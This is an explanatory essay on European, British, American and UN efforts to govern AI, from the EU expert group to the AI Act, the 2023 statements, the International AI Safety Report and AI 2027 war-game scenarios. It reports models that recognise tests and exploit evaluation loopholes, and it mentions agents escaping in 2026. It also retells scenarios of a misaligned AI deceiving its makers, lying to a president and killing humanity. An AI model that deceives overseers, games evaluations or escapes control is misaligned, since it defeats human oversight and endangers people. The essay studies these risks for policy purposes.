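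He also called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense. He argued that only people can be trustworthy and that reliable AI will only make a dishonest government better at behaving badly. The group's draft partly addresses this objection, because it applies trust to the makers of a system and the laws that govern it as well as to the machine. A year later, Metzinger still objected to the concept but called the Commission's continued emphasis on trustworthiness ethically laudable.

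Others were much happier with the result. In a statement quoted by Euronews (2019), Commission vice-president Andrus Ansip said ethical AI could become a competitive advantage for Europe, and IBM, which had a member in the group, recommended the approach to other countries. EUA, the association Metzinger represented, also welcomed the guidelines. This praise does not refute his charge, since a company hoping to avoid regulation would also praise a voluntary code.

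A better reply is that the guidelines were only a first step. The group had said in its draft that they were not a substitute for regulation or meant to deter it, and that policy recommendations would follow. In June 2019 the same group, with the same industry members, went further and called for a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals and for restrictions on automated lethal weapons. It is hard to see why companies would have let this through if they had been able to veto whatever they disliked in the April guidelines.

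The Commission was less receptive to the later advice than this reply suggests. In February 2020 it published a White Paper on AI, its first detailed plan for regulation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, Metzinger and another member, the Vienna philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that officials had written the White Paper without direct input from the group and without waiting for its final results, and that members had to read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

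Their complaint about professorships is weaker than their others. The group had recommended 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, and the Commission ignored the recommendation. Metzinger later complained in *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021) that the draft AI law also left them out. But a product safety law would be an unusual place to create professorships, and the proposal would have benefited the universities he was there to represent.

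There is little evidence that the ethics debate delayed legislation. The group suspended its work on legal recommendations in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, as Klöver and Fanta reported, and Digitaleurope saw little need for stricter laws. But the recommendations came out only about a month later than planned. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, so if ethics washing was meant to prevent regulation altogether, it failed.

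### What came back in the AI Act

The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024. Article 5 prohibits eight practices, and two of them correspond to red lines from 2018.

| Contested in the group, 2018 | AI Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Article 5 bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
| Identification by facial recognition | Article 5 bans live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions for finding victims, preventing attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes |
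| AI that hides what it is | No ban, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI unless it is obvious |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the law, which exempts purely military uses |
| AI beyond human understanding or control | No ban; high-risk systems need human oversight, and makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Artificial consciousness | Nothing |

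The other prohibitions cover manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, scraping facial images to build databases, reading emotions at work or school, and using biometric data to infer traits such as political opinions. The group had mentioned several of these subjects but had not given them their own red lines.

The strongest case that the expert group influenced the law concerns social scoring. Its members had formally asked for a ban, and the ban in the Commission's first proposal applied only to public authorities, as had the warning in the group's December draft. Lucilla Sioli, the official who explained the work plan at the group's first meeting, later led the directorate that prepared the law, so the group's arguments could easily have reached its drafters. But China's social credit system was notorious by then, and it was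 politically easy to ban something that no European government admitted to wanting. The Commission might well have proposed the ban without the group's request. National governments and the Parliament later extended it to private companies.

The group can't claim much credit for the EU's limits on facial recognition, because there are too many other explanations for them. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that the company Clearview AI had collected billions of faces from the internet. A leaked draft of the White Paper suggested a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places, but the Commission dropped the idea. Campaign groups formed the Reclaim Your Face coalition, and in 2021 Europe's data protection authorities asked for a general ban. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to prohibit live identification in public without exceptions, but national governments got the exceptions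 restored that December. The final law was less strict than Metzinger's original position.

Metzinger blamed the arms lobby for the omission of weapons, but in the same interview with Forschung & Lehre he also said that some members of the group had preferred to leave the question to national governments. The EU treaties provide a simpler explanation, since they reserve national security to the member states. Lobbying may have contributed, but even without it the Commission would have struggled to ban such weapons in a law about the internal market.

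The concern about control later returned, seemingly more because of events than any briefing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while the Parliament and governments were still negotiating, and they added duties for the makers of the largest models. The preamble now mentions problems of control and alignment with human intent, a subject that two members of the expert group had reportedly been ready to resign over in 2019.

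The less controversial parts of the guidelines are easier to trace in the Act. Its preamble names the 2019 guidelines and their seven principles, and its duties for high-risk systems include many of the same requirements, such as human oversight, robustness and transparency. So the group influenced the law, but mainly through the requirements its industry members could accept.

### Artificial suffering

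Metzinger's most unusual request concerned harm to machines. In the charter that grew out of his 2017 lecture, he proposed that the EU ban research that aims to create artificial consciousness or risks doing so. In his 2021 paper *Artificial Suffering*, he asked for a global moratorium on such research until 2050, open to revision as knowledge improved.

Metzinger argues that a system can suffer if it is conscious, has a model of itself as a subject, enters states that it experiences as bad, and cannot recognise those states as mere products of its own model. Nobody knows which machines, if any, could meet these conditions, because there is no accepted theory of consciousness. But software is easy to copy, so one mistake could quickly multiply suffering. Metzinger therefore wants researchers to stop work that risks creating such systems, even before they know whether the danger is real.

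A ban on knowingly risking machine consciousness would be hard to enforce because nobody can measure the risk. Under a narrow reading, it would affect only the few laboratories that openly try to build conscious machines, which the expert group's draft said existed in France, the United States and Japan. A broader reading could stop much of AI research because of a possibility that many philosophers reject. Metzinger can reply that the narrow version is worth having and would burden few researchers, though it would do nothing about consciousness that arises by accident.

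Metzinger's ideas came closest to official adoption in the December 2018 draft guidelines, where a footnote warned that artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering. The final guidelines still mentioned artificial consciousness but dropped the warning. No government appears to have adopted the proposed moratorium.

### A seat compared with outside advice

Metzinger's seat in the expert group let him write official text, which Ord could not do from Oxford. It also put red lines on the agenda of a Commission body about two and a half years before the Commission proposed its bans. His criticism became newsworthy because he could describe from the inside how the group had watered down its own document. Outsiders can learn from the Commission's slides and agendas that the group had planned a chapter on red lines, but not who wanted it removed.

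In exchange, Metzinger had to get 51 colleagues to accept every sentence, and some of them were prepared to walk out, whereas Ord could publish his one-in-ten estimate without asking anyone. Metzinger also put his name, and that of European universities, to a compromise he was not proud of, and he spent much of two years on a group whose advice the Commission felt free to bypass.

Some members of the expert group also lobbied from outside it. Pachl's organisation and the digital rights group Access Now, whose Fanny Hidvégi was also a member, continued to lobby over the AI Act while the Parliament and governments negotiated it. Metzinger's membership had ended in 2020, before the Act was proposed.

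## The 2023 statements, the Bletchley summit and the International AI Safety Report

A public statement doesn't need approval from a committee like Metzinger's, but governments have no duty to respond to it. Two American non-profits each published one in the spring of 2023, and 28 countries and the European Union had agreed by November to support an official scientific report on advanced AI. Politicians had reasons besides the statements to take an interest, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and more than 100 million people were using it by January (Murray, 2023).

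### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

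According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else saw only the finished text. Elon Musk signed, as did several people from the earlier British and European efforts, including Huw Price, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Jaan Tallinn and Olle Häggström. Few signatories worked at the leading laboratories. The letter leaked on social media before the institute was ready, and somebody added false names. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the institute later gave the total as 31,810.

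No laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that summer. The institute had expected competition to be the obstacle. It argued that the companies would privately welcome a pause but could not risk stopping alone. When people worried that China or a rival firm would catch up, it replied that six months was too short for that. But it conceded that the governance reforms in the letter, which the pause was meant to make room for, would also take longer than six months.

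The institute's better argument was that the letter would create political will. A few days after publication, it had little evidence for this. UNESCO had used the letter to urge its members to move faster on AI ethics, but only on principles they had adopted in 2021. The institute also pointed to a request by the Center for AI and Digital Policy that American regulators stop new releases of GPT. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the request does not show that the letter persuaded anyone new.

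### A sentence without a demand

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement on 30 May. Its 22 words included the claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by then. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which avoided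 the problem of false names.

The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, left out policy on purpose. He told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions "dilutes the message", and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about the risks or the remedies. He also said that many people in the field had voiced their concerns only in private. According to the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to make it easier for experts to speak about the most severe risks, which they had found hard to do. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, posted on the day of its release, the center said it hoped to bring the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming extreme.

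The statement achieved that aim, since a minister could now raise the risk of extinction and cite the heads of three leading companies. But signing it did not commit anyone to do anything. Three weeks later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems as high-risk under the AI Act. Altman could sign the statement without contradicting that position, because he had agreed only that the problem was important.

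Some critics thought the companies were advertising. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* called the warning possible hype. Others feared that it would distract from present harms, a claim that researchers have since tested in survey experiments. David Krueger, an AI researcher, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the publicity theory was "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic (transcript on openparliament.ca). He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Krueger is not a neutral witness, since he had proposed the idea of a one-sentence statement, but he is right that the companies did not invent the argument. This does not explain why their chief executives endorsed it in May 2023, when legislators were starting to discuss regulation.

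### How far the statements moved governments

The dates are the best evidence on what the two texts caused.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The British government announces a taskforce on large AI models |
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 24 April | The government gives the taskforce £100 million |
| 16 May | Altman asks a Senate subcommittee to license powerful AI |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets Altman, Hassabis and Amodei |
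| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety |
| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen quotes the statement |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes it |
| 1–2 November | Bletchley summit |

The taskforce was older than both texts. Ministers had planned it to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe, and its focus moved towards extreme risks after Ian Hogarth became its chairman in June. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written an essay for the Financial Times in April calling for a slower race to what he called "God-like AI". Sunak had also heard the argument in person before the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Downing Street's account of his meeting with the three chief executives on 24 May listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed.

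The case for the statement's influence rests on two leaders quoting it word for word within five months of its release. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She also proposed a body to assess the risks and benefits of AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Sunak quoted the same sentence in his speech before the summit and also named the IPCC as a model.

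Neither leader needed the statement to reach those proposals, however. France and Canada had announced an international panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC, in 2018. Von der Leyen had promised a law on AI before she took office. In the same address she offered European start-ups access to public supercomputers, which ran against the aim of the pause letter. On the day she spoke, an AFP report in The Peninsula (2023) traced leaders' worries to the popularity of ChatGPT and image generators.

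The statement's effect is also hard to separate from that of the companies' lobbying, because the same people were behind both. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, whose signatures made the headlines, already had access to heads of government. The statement's most likely effect was to let Sunak build a summit around extreme risks without looking eccentric. ChatGPT and the companies' lobbying might well have led to a summit without the statement, but perhaps one that focused more on jobs and investment.

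### Bletchley

About 150 people attended the summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there, including those of the United States and China, agreed a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and they gave as much space to fairness, privacy and the benefits of AI as to these harms.

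The declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" also appears in the preamble to the AI Act, where legislators attribute it to international approaches. Negotiators finished the main bargaining over the Act five weeks after Bletchley. Evidence that outreach on AI influenced a law is rarely clearer than this, although a preamble only guides the law's interpretation and creates no duties.

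On the second day a smaller group agreed that governments should test new models before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China was not part of the group. Britain turned its taskforce into an AI Safety Institute to do the testing. The companies' cooperation was voluntary, and Britain passed no law to require it.

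The summit gave less support to the pause letter's proposals. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists more ambitious ideas that participants wanted to discuss again. These included that developers might have to prove a model safe before releasing it, which resembles the letter's standard of safety beyond a reasonable doubt, and that governments should start testing models during training. The list does not include a general pause. Participants also disagreed about which risks should come first, and many wanted governments to tackle bias, disinformation and inequality with the same urgency.

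### The US Senate, 2023 to 2024

Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. Bengio said he had once expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but now thought it might take only a few years. He asked for regulation, international agreements and research into defences against AI that escapes control. Russell wanted a regulator that could remove unsafe systems from the market, and a compulsory off-switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help far more people make biological weapons.

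In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed an independent body to license developers of powerful models. Altman had asked the same subcommittee for licensing two months before the scientists testified, which makes it hard to credit them with the idea. All three July witnesses may still have made it more respectable, since senators might reasonably distrust a company that asks for a licence its smaller rivals could struggle to get. Congress did not enact the proposal.

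Separately, the Democratic Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and three colleagues held nine closed AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 to educate senators. News coverage of the first forum focused mostly on the company chiefs, though union and civil rights leaders also attended. At the December forum on "doomsday scenarios", Bengio and Russell debated sceptics such as the AI scientist Andrew Ng.

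The senators published a roadmap in May 2024. Members of the Senate had heard the case for extreme risk from some of its best advocates, but they agreed most readily on money for innovation. The roadmap recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI innovation and mostly left regulation to the Senate's committees. The Future of Life Institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) acknowledges that the senators also recognised the uncertainty around artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks), asked committees to consider rules based on what a model can do, and recommended a ban on social scoring. But the institute had wanted independent audits, licences and strict liability for the most advanced systems, and it worried, correctly, that committees would take too long, particularly with an election in November.

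### The dispute over funded fellows and think tanks

Politico investigated who was advising the two governments. Laurie Clarke reported from London in September 2023 that people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, had shaped Sunak's plans. Brendan Bordelon reported from Washington in October on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the institute's money came from Open Philanthropy.

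Critics argued that the fellows might prioritise extinction over discrimination, jobs or copyright because their funder cares about it. They also argued that licensing, which many in this network favoured, could protect the leading companies from competition. They saw a conflict of interest over licensing because Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

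Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied that the programme exists to promote particular policies, and Open Philanthropy said that the fellows did not work for it. Under Horizon's arrangements, each office interviews candidates, picks its own fellow and directs the fellow's work. These arrangements are a reasonable answer to the suggestion that a donor was giving orders, but they do not fully address the worry about selection. A programme that recruits people interested in AI policy through networks close to its funder will tend to find people who share the funder's priorities, even if nobody asks for their views.

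Politico reported in December that the RAND Corporation had helped to shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their largest training runs. RAND, a large research institute, had received over $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. It defended the independence of its research. RAND has advised American governments for decades, so officials had reason to consult it regardless of its donors. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which shows that influence over an executive order may matter little after an election.

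The British taskforce's first progress report, in September 2023, listed the Center for AI Safety as a partner, and Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as members of its advisory board. The Center had just campaigned on the risk of extinction from AI and was now helping the government study it. But the board also included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, neither of whom belonged to the AI safety movement. The new taskforce also needed people who could test models for dangerous abilities, and there were few to choose from in 2023.

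Whether the access was undue depends on who else had it. Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had also funded a group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Company lobbyists had far more money and staff than the safety groups. Civil rights organisations had neither the money nor the staff, and their complaint is the strongest made in 2023. Disclosure would help more than excluding one funder, because an office that wants technical staff but has no budget for them will take them from whoever pays.

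### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The most durable result of the Bletchley summit is a scientific report, which the British government commissioned Bengio to chair and the countries at the summit agreed to support. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the report summarises published research on what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. It must state where experts agree and disagree, and it may not recommend policies.

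Bengio chooses the writers and has the final say over scope and wording. Each participating government nominates someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The nominees include both civil servants and academics. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, for example, and China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the pause letter. Outside specialists read early drafts. Senior advisers, companies, civil society organisations and the panel then review a combined version. The writers decide which comments to accept.

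If panel members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat try to find a consensus. If they fail, Bengio decides, and dissenting members can have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix. A member cannot stop the report by walking out. By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and two members of the European expert group reportedly got a passage on long-term risk cut down by threatening to leave.

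The drawback is that much depends on one man, who signed both of the 2023 statements. Readers who think the danger is exaggerated may expect the report to exaggerate it too. It is some reassurance that two Princeton computer scientists known for arguing that AI is a normal technology contributed in 2026, Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer. But the British circle described earlier is also well represented. The Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience supplied writers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Anders Sandberg reviewed drafts informally.

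### Three editions

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024) came out in an interim version in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The full version, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It listed nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An annual report dates quickly in this field, so the team added two short updates that autumn. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues 2025) covered new capabilities in October, and a second update by Bengio and colleagues covered technical safeguards and risk management in November.

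*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. It omits the 2025 edition's treatment of bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, but keeps effects on jobs and human autonomy. It also adds scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, because policymakers had to plan under so much uncertainty. There is a good reason for the narrower scope, since other bodies cover the omitted subjects, but it also moved the report closer to the concerns of the 2023 signatories and away from those of their critics.

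In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. This weakens the pre-release testing that governments had agreed on at Bletchley. It also bears directly on Bostrom's warning that good behaviour in tests might not last, though it does not show that the models were hiding hostile goals.

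The International AI Safety Report describes the choice facing governments as an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not tell ministers which mistake is worse. Its rules did not allow that, and many of the contributing governments would probably have objected.

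### Which governments back it, and who uses it

The 2026 report lists panel members nominated by China, India, Brazil, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, most of the large European countries and the EU. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that nominating a member does not mean a government endorses the report, and they describe the panel's comments as technical feedback. The United States, which signed the Bletchley Declaration and has most of the leading AI companies, is not on the list, but some of those companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

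The British and Indian ministers who wrote forewords to the report praised different things. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said a shared understanding of AI was a way to build trust and encourage adoption. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, stressed open models and fair access to computing power and data. Each found support for a policy his government already had. Officials can use a scientific report this way, but the forewords are weak evidence that the report changed the ministers' minds.

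Panel members are supposed to promote the findings in their own countries, according to *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government notice that lists them. California provides a better sign that the report is used, even though the US government is missing from the 2026 list. In June 2025 a working group appointed by California's governor cited the report's January edition in its advice on frontier AI, and in September the state adopted a transparency law for frontier developers that built on the group's work. The link is still partly personal, because Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the Californian advice, also wrote for the international report in 2026.

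The EU has the same overlap, since Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. An idea common to the code and the report could therefore have come from him directly. A civil servant in a small country can also use the report to check a company's claims without hiring a team of specialists, and this more modest use may be its main value to officials. Nobody has published a study of how often this happens.

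### The UN's scientific panel

The United Nations now has its own assessment, produced by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024, and the General Assembly appointed 40 members to it in February 2026 over American objections. According to the UN's FAQ, the panel produces annual reports and thematic briefs and gives them to all member states at the same time to inform a Global Dialogue on AI governance.

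The UN panel has a wider remit than Bengio's and a more representative membership, so it has a better claim to speak to countries that were not at Bletchley. It is also closer to diplomacy. Governments wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical support and stay out of the panel's conclusions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. They even declined to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office.

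In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not made clear how it understands or secures its independence. Virginia Dignum was one of the two members reported to have threatened to leave the European expert group, so her doubts about official panels extend beyond those that emphasise extinction.

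The two reports could complement each other. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had recommended a separate annual assessment of advanced AI. It argued that a UN process would be slower and have less technical depth, and that putting both under one organisation could compromise the narrower report. Bengio and colleagues said they narrowed their 2026 edition partly because of the UN panel's broader work. A government can still pick whichever assessment suits it, though this matters less while neither recommends specific policies.

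### The statements of 2025 and 2026

In its October 2025 statement on superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute again made a demand. The pause letter had asked for six months, but the new statement called for a prohibition with no end date, to be lifted only with strong public support and a scientific consensus on safety.

Hinton and Bengio signed again. So did people who agree on little else, including Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The number of signatures on the institute's site later reached 134,015, more than four times the pause letter's total. But Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign. All three had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which proposed no policy, whereas the new statement would have stopped part of their work. Campaigners have to choose between broad public support and support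 from the people building the technology, and the statement's organisers chose the public.

No government adopted the prohibition. The voluntary accord of September 2026 lets the six companies that joined it keep developing more capable systems. Employees of AI companies published their own letter in July 2026, the same summer that OpenAI's agents escaped, so the letter's effect on later policy would be very hard to separate from the escape's.

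## Scenarios and exercises for national security officials

The 2023 statements warned governments that AI might cause a catastrophe but did not explain how. Officials who plan for emergencies need a sequence of events to work out what they would notice first and what they could still do. Armed forces have long done this by writing scenarios and playing them through, and AI researchers borrowed the method.

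Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to happen exactly as described. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has only about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of ten). Yet readers often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. An official who has read a vivid account of one route to disaster may prepare only for that route. But a catastrophe could come about in many ways, so the low odds of any single story are a poor guide to the total risk.

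### "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland had ranked first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it readable. According to his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, the team also includes Jonas Vollmer, whose investment firm bought an early stake in Anthropic. Critics of the field look for such ties, although the scenario does not portray AI companies favourably.

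The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. The forecast through the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027 on, it depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the team say they are substantially less certain about that period.

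AI 2027 expresses AI's speed-up of algorithmic research as a multiplier. In June 2027 the multiplier reaches 10, meaning that OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, improves its algorithms ten times as fast as it would without AI. Better algorithms account for about half of ordinary progress. The other half comes from extra computing power, which arrives no faster than before, so total progress is a little over five times the normal rate (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5). By September the multiplier is about 50. Nearly everything dramatic in the scenario follows from these figures, so they are a good place to start for anyone who doubts it.

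In the story, OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents to do its research, and China steals the second. The fourth, finished in September 2027, is better than any human at AI research, but its training rewarded it for succeeding at tasks and seeming honest, so it does not have the values its makers intended. The staff find evidence of this, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using the agent while China is two months behind. In the "race" ending, they keep using it. The agent designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor wins the government's trust and eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut the agent down and build systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but the few people who control the resulting superintelligence have enormous power.

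The team says that neither ending is a recommendation. A commentator on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk, finds the slowdown ending full of "wildly optimistic miracles" (MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*). In the original scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of other companies. AI Futures Project's sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), cuts the lead to one month because several real companies were close together by early 2026. The shorter lead makes the slowdown ending look even harder to achieve, since a company only one month ahead could hardly switch off its best model without falling behind.

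Officials may get more from the story's minor details than from its endings. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI safety institute before deployment, but it counts only external release as deployment, so the British government knows nothing about the systems the company uses internally. A British civil servant who reads this can check whether the real agreements have the same gap.

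JD Vance, the American vice president, is the most senior known reader of *AI 2027*. "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times in May 2025, referring to Kokotajlo. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. He evidently understood the scenario's central dilemma, but there is little sign that the paper changed policy. In February he had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, and in July the White House titled its AI plan *Winning the Race*. The plan did include research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

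The scenario's title caused trouble, and in November 2025 the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their median forecasts were somewhat later. A forecaster can think 2027 is more likely than any other year and still think a later date is more likely than not. A minister who remembers only the title may dismiss the whole argument if 2028 arrives without incident.

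In February 2026 Kokotajlo's team graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. They had expected coding agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the middle of 2025, but the best score that summer was about 75%. The scenario takes 32 months to get from publication to superintelligence in December 2027. At 65% of the speed it would take 49 months, until about May 2029. This calculation is crude because a delay in automating research would slow down everything after it. The team also graded its own work, but few people who brief governments publish forecasts precise enough to grade. Kokotajlo had this record when he testified to the Senate in September 2026.

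### How a tabletop exercise runs

Kokotajlo's team also runs the scenario as an afternoon-long game for about a dozen people. The organiser assigns one person to play the American president and another to run the leading AI company. Others represent China or rival companies, and one person plays the AI systems. Only that player knows the systems' actual goals.

The organiser first describes the starting point, usually a moment when AI has begun to automate AI research. In each turn, players bargain openly and in private, then decide what to do over the next few months of the game. They tell the organiser about any secret moves, such as stealing a rival's model. The organiser works out the combined result of all the moves, announces what the characters would know, and starts the next turn. When the game ends, the players reveal their hidden moves in a debrief, where the president may learn,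 for example, that the AI adviser she relied on had been lying to her since the second turn.

Intelligence Rising, which Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre developed with colleagues elsewhere, is more like a board game. Teams play governments and companies. In each turn, which covers about two years, they set open and secret policies, choose research to invest in from a chart showing which technologies lead to which, and roll dice to see whether it succeeds.

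RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI) use its "Day After" format, which it devised in the 1990s for nuclear crises. Participants act as the president's senior security advisers and face a crisis that has already begun. In one exercise, called Robot Insurgency, they must respond to a massive cyberattack without knowing whether a foreign state or an AI outside human control is behind it. They then return to the present and discuss what the government could do now to prepare better.

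In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Avin and three co-authors summarised 43 games and reported that races were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were hard to keep robust, and that cybersecurity was critical. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, the choice of response depended heavily on who or what was responsible for the attack. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played a rogue AI in one crisis simulation and wrote that it had changed how he thought about AI risk.

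All of this evidence comes from organisers and willing participants, and none of the three groups appears to have published a comparison with similar people who did not play. If the rules make AI progress fast and set two great powers against each other, players will conclude that fast progress between rivals is dangerous because the rules lead them there. A game is better evidence about its players than about AI risk. It can show, for instance, whether any of them knows who has the legal power to shut down a data centre. Organisers could measure a game's effect on players with a small randomised trial, in which half of the invited officials play a few months after the rest and everyone answers questions in between.

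### Two Senate hearings on one afternoon

On 19 September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND told a Senate hearing on AI and national security that existing AI could already help terrorists to cause a pandemic (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about the danger, he said that RAND was still measuring it by comparing teams that planned a biological attack with and without AI. He could not discuss the interim results.

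Dewey Murdick, who directed a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, was less alarmed because he thought dangerous information was already very easy to get. He said other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, probably mattered more. RAND published its results in January 2024 and found that teams with chatbots did not produce plans that were significantly more viable than those of teams without them. Alstott had claimed more than his own institution could yet show, although the result does not apply to the much more capable later models.

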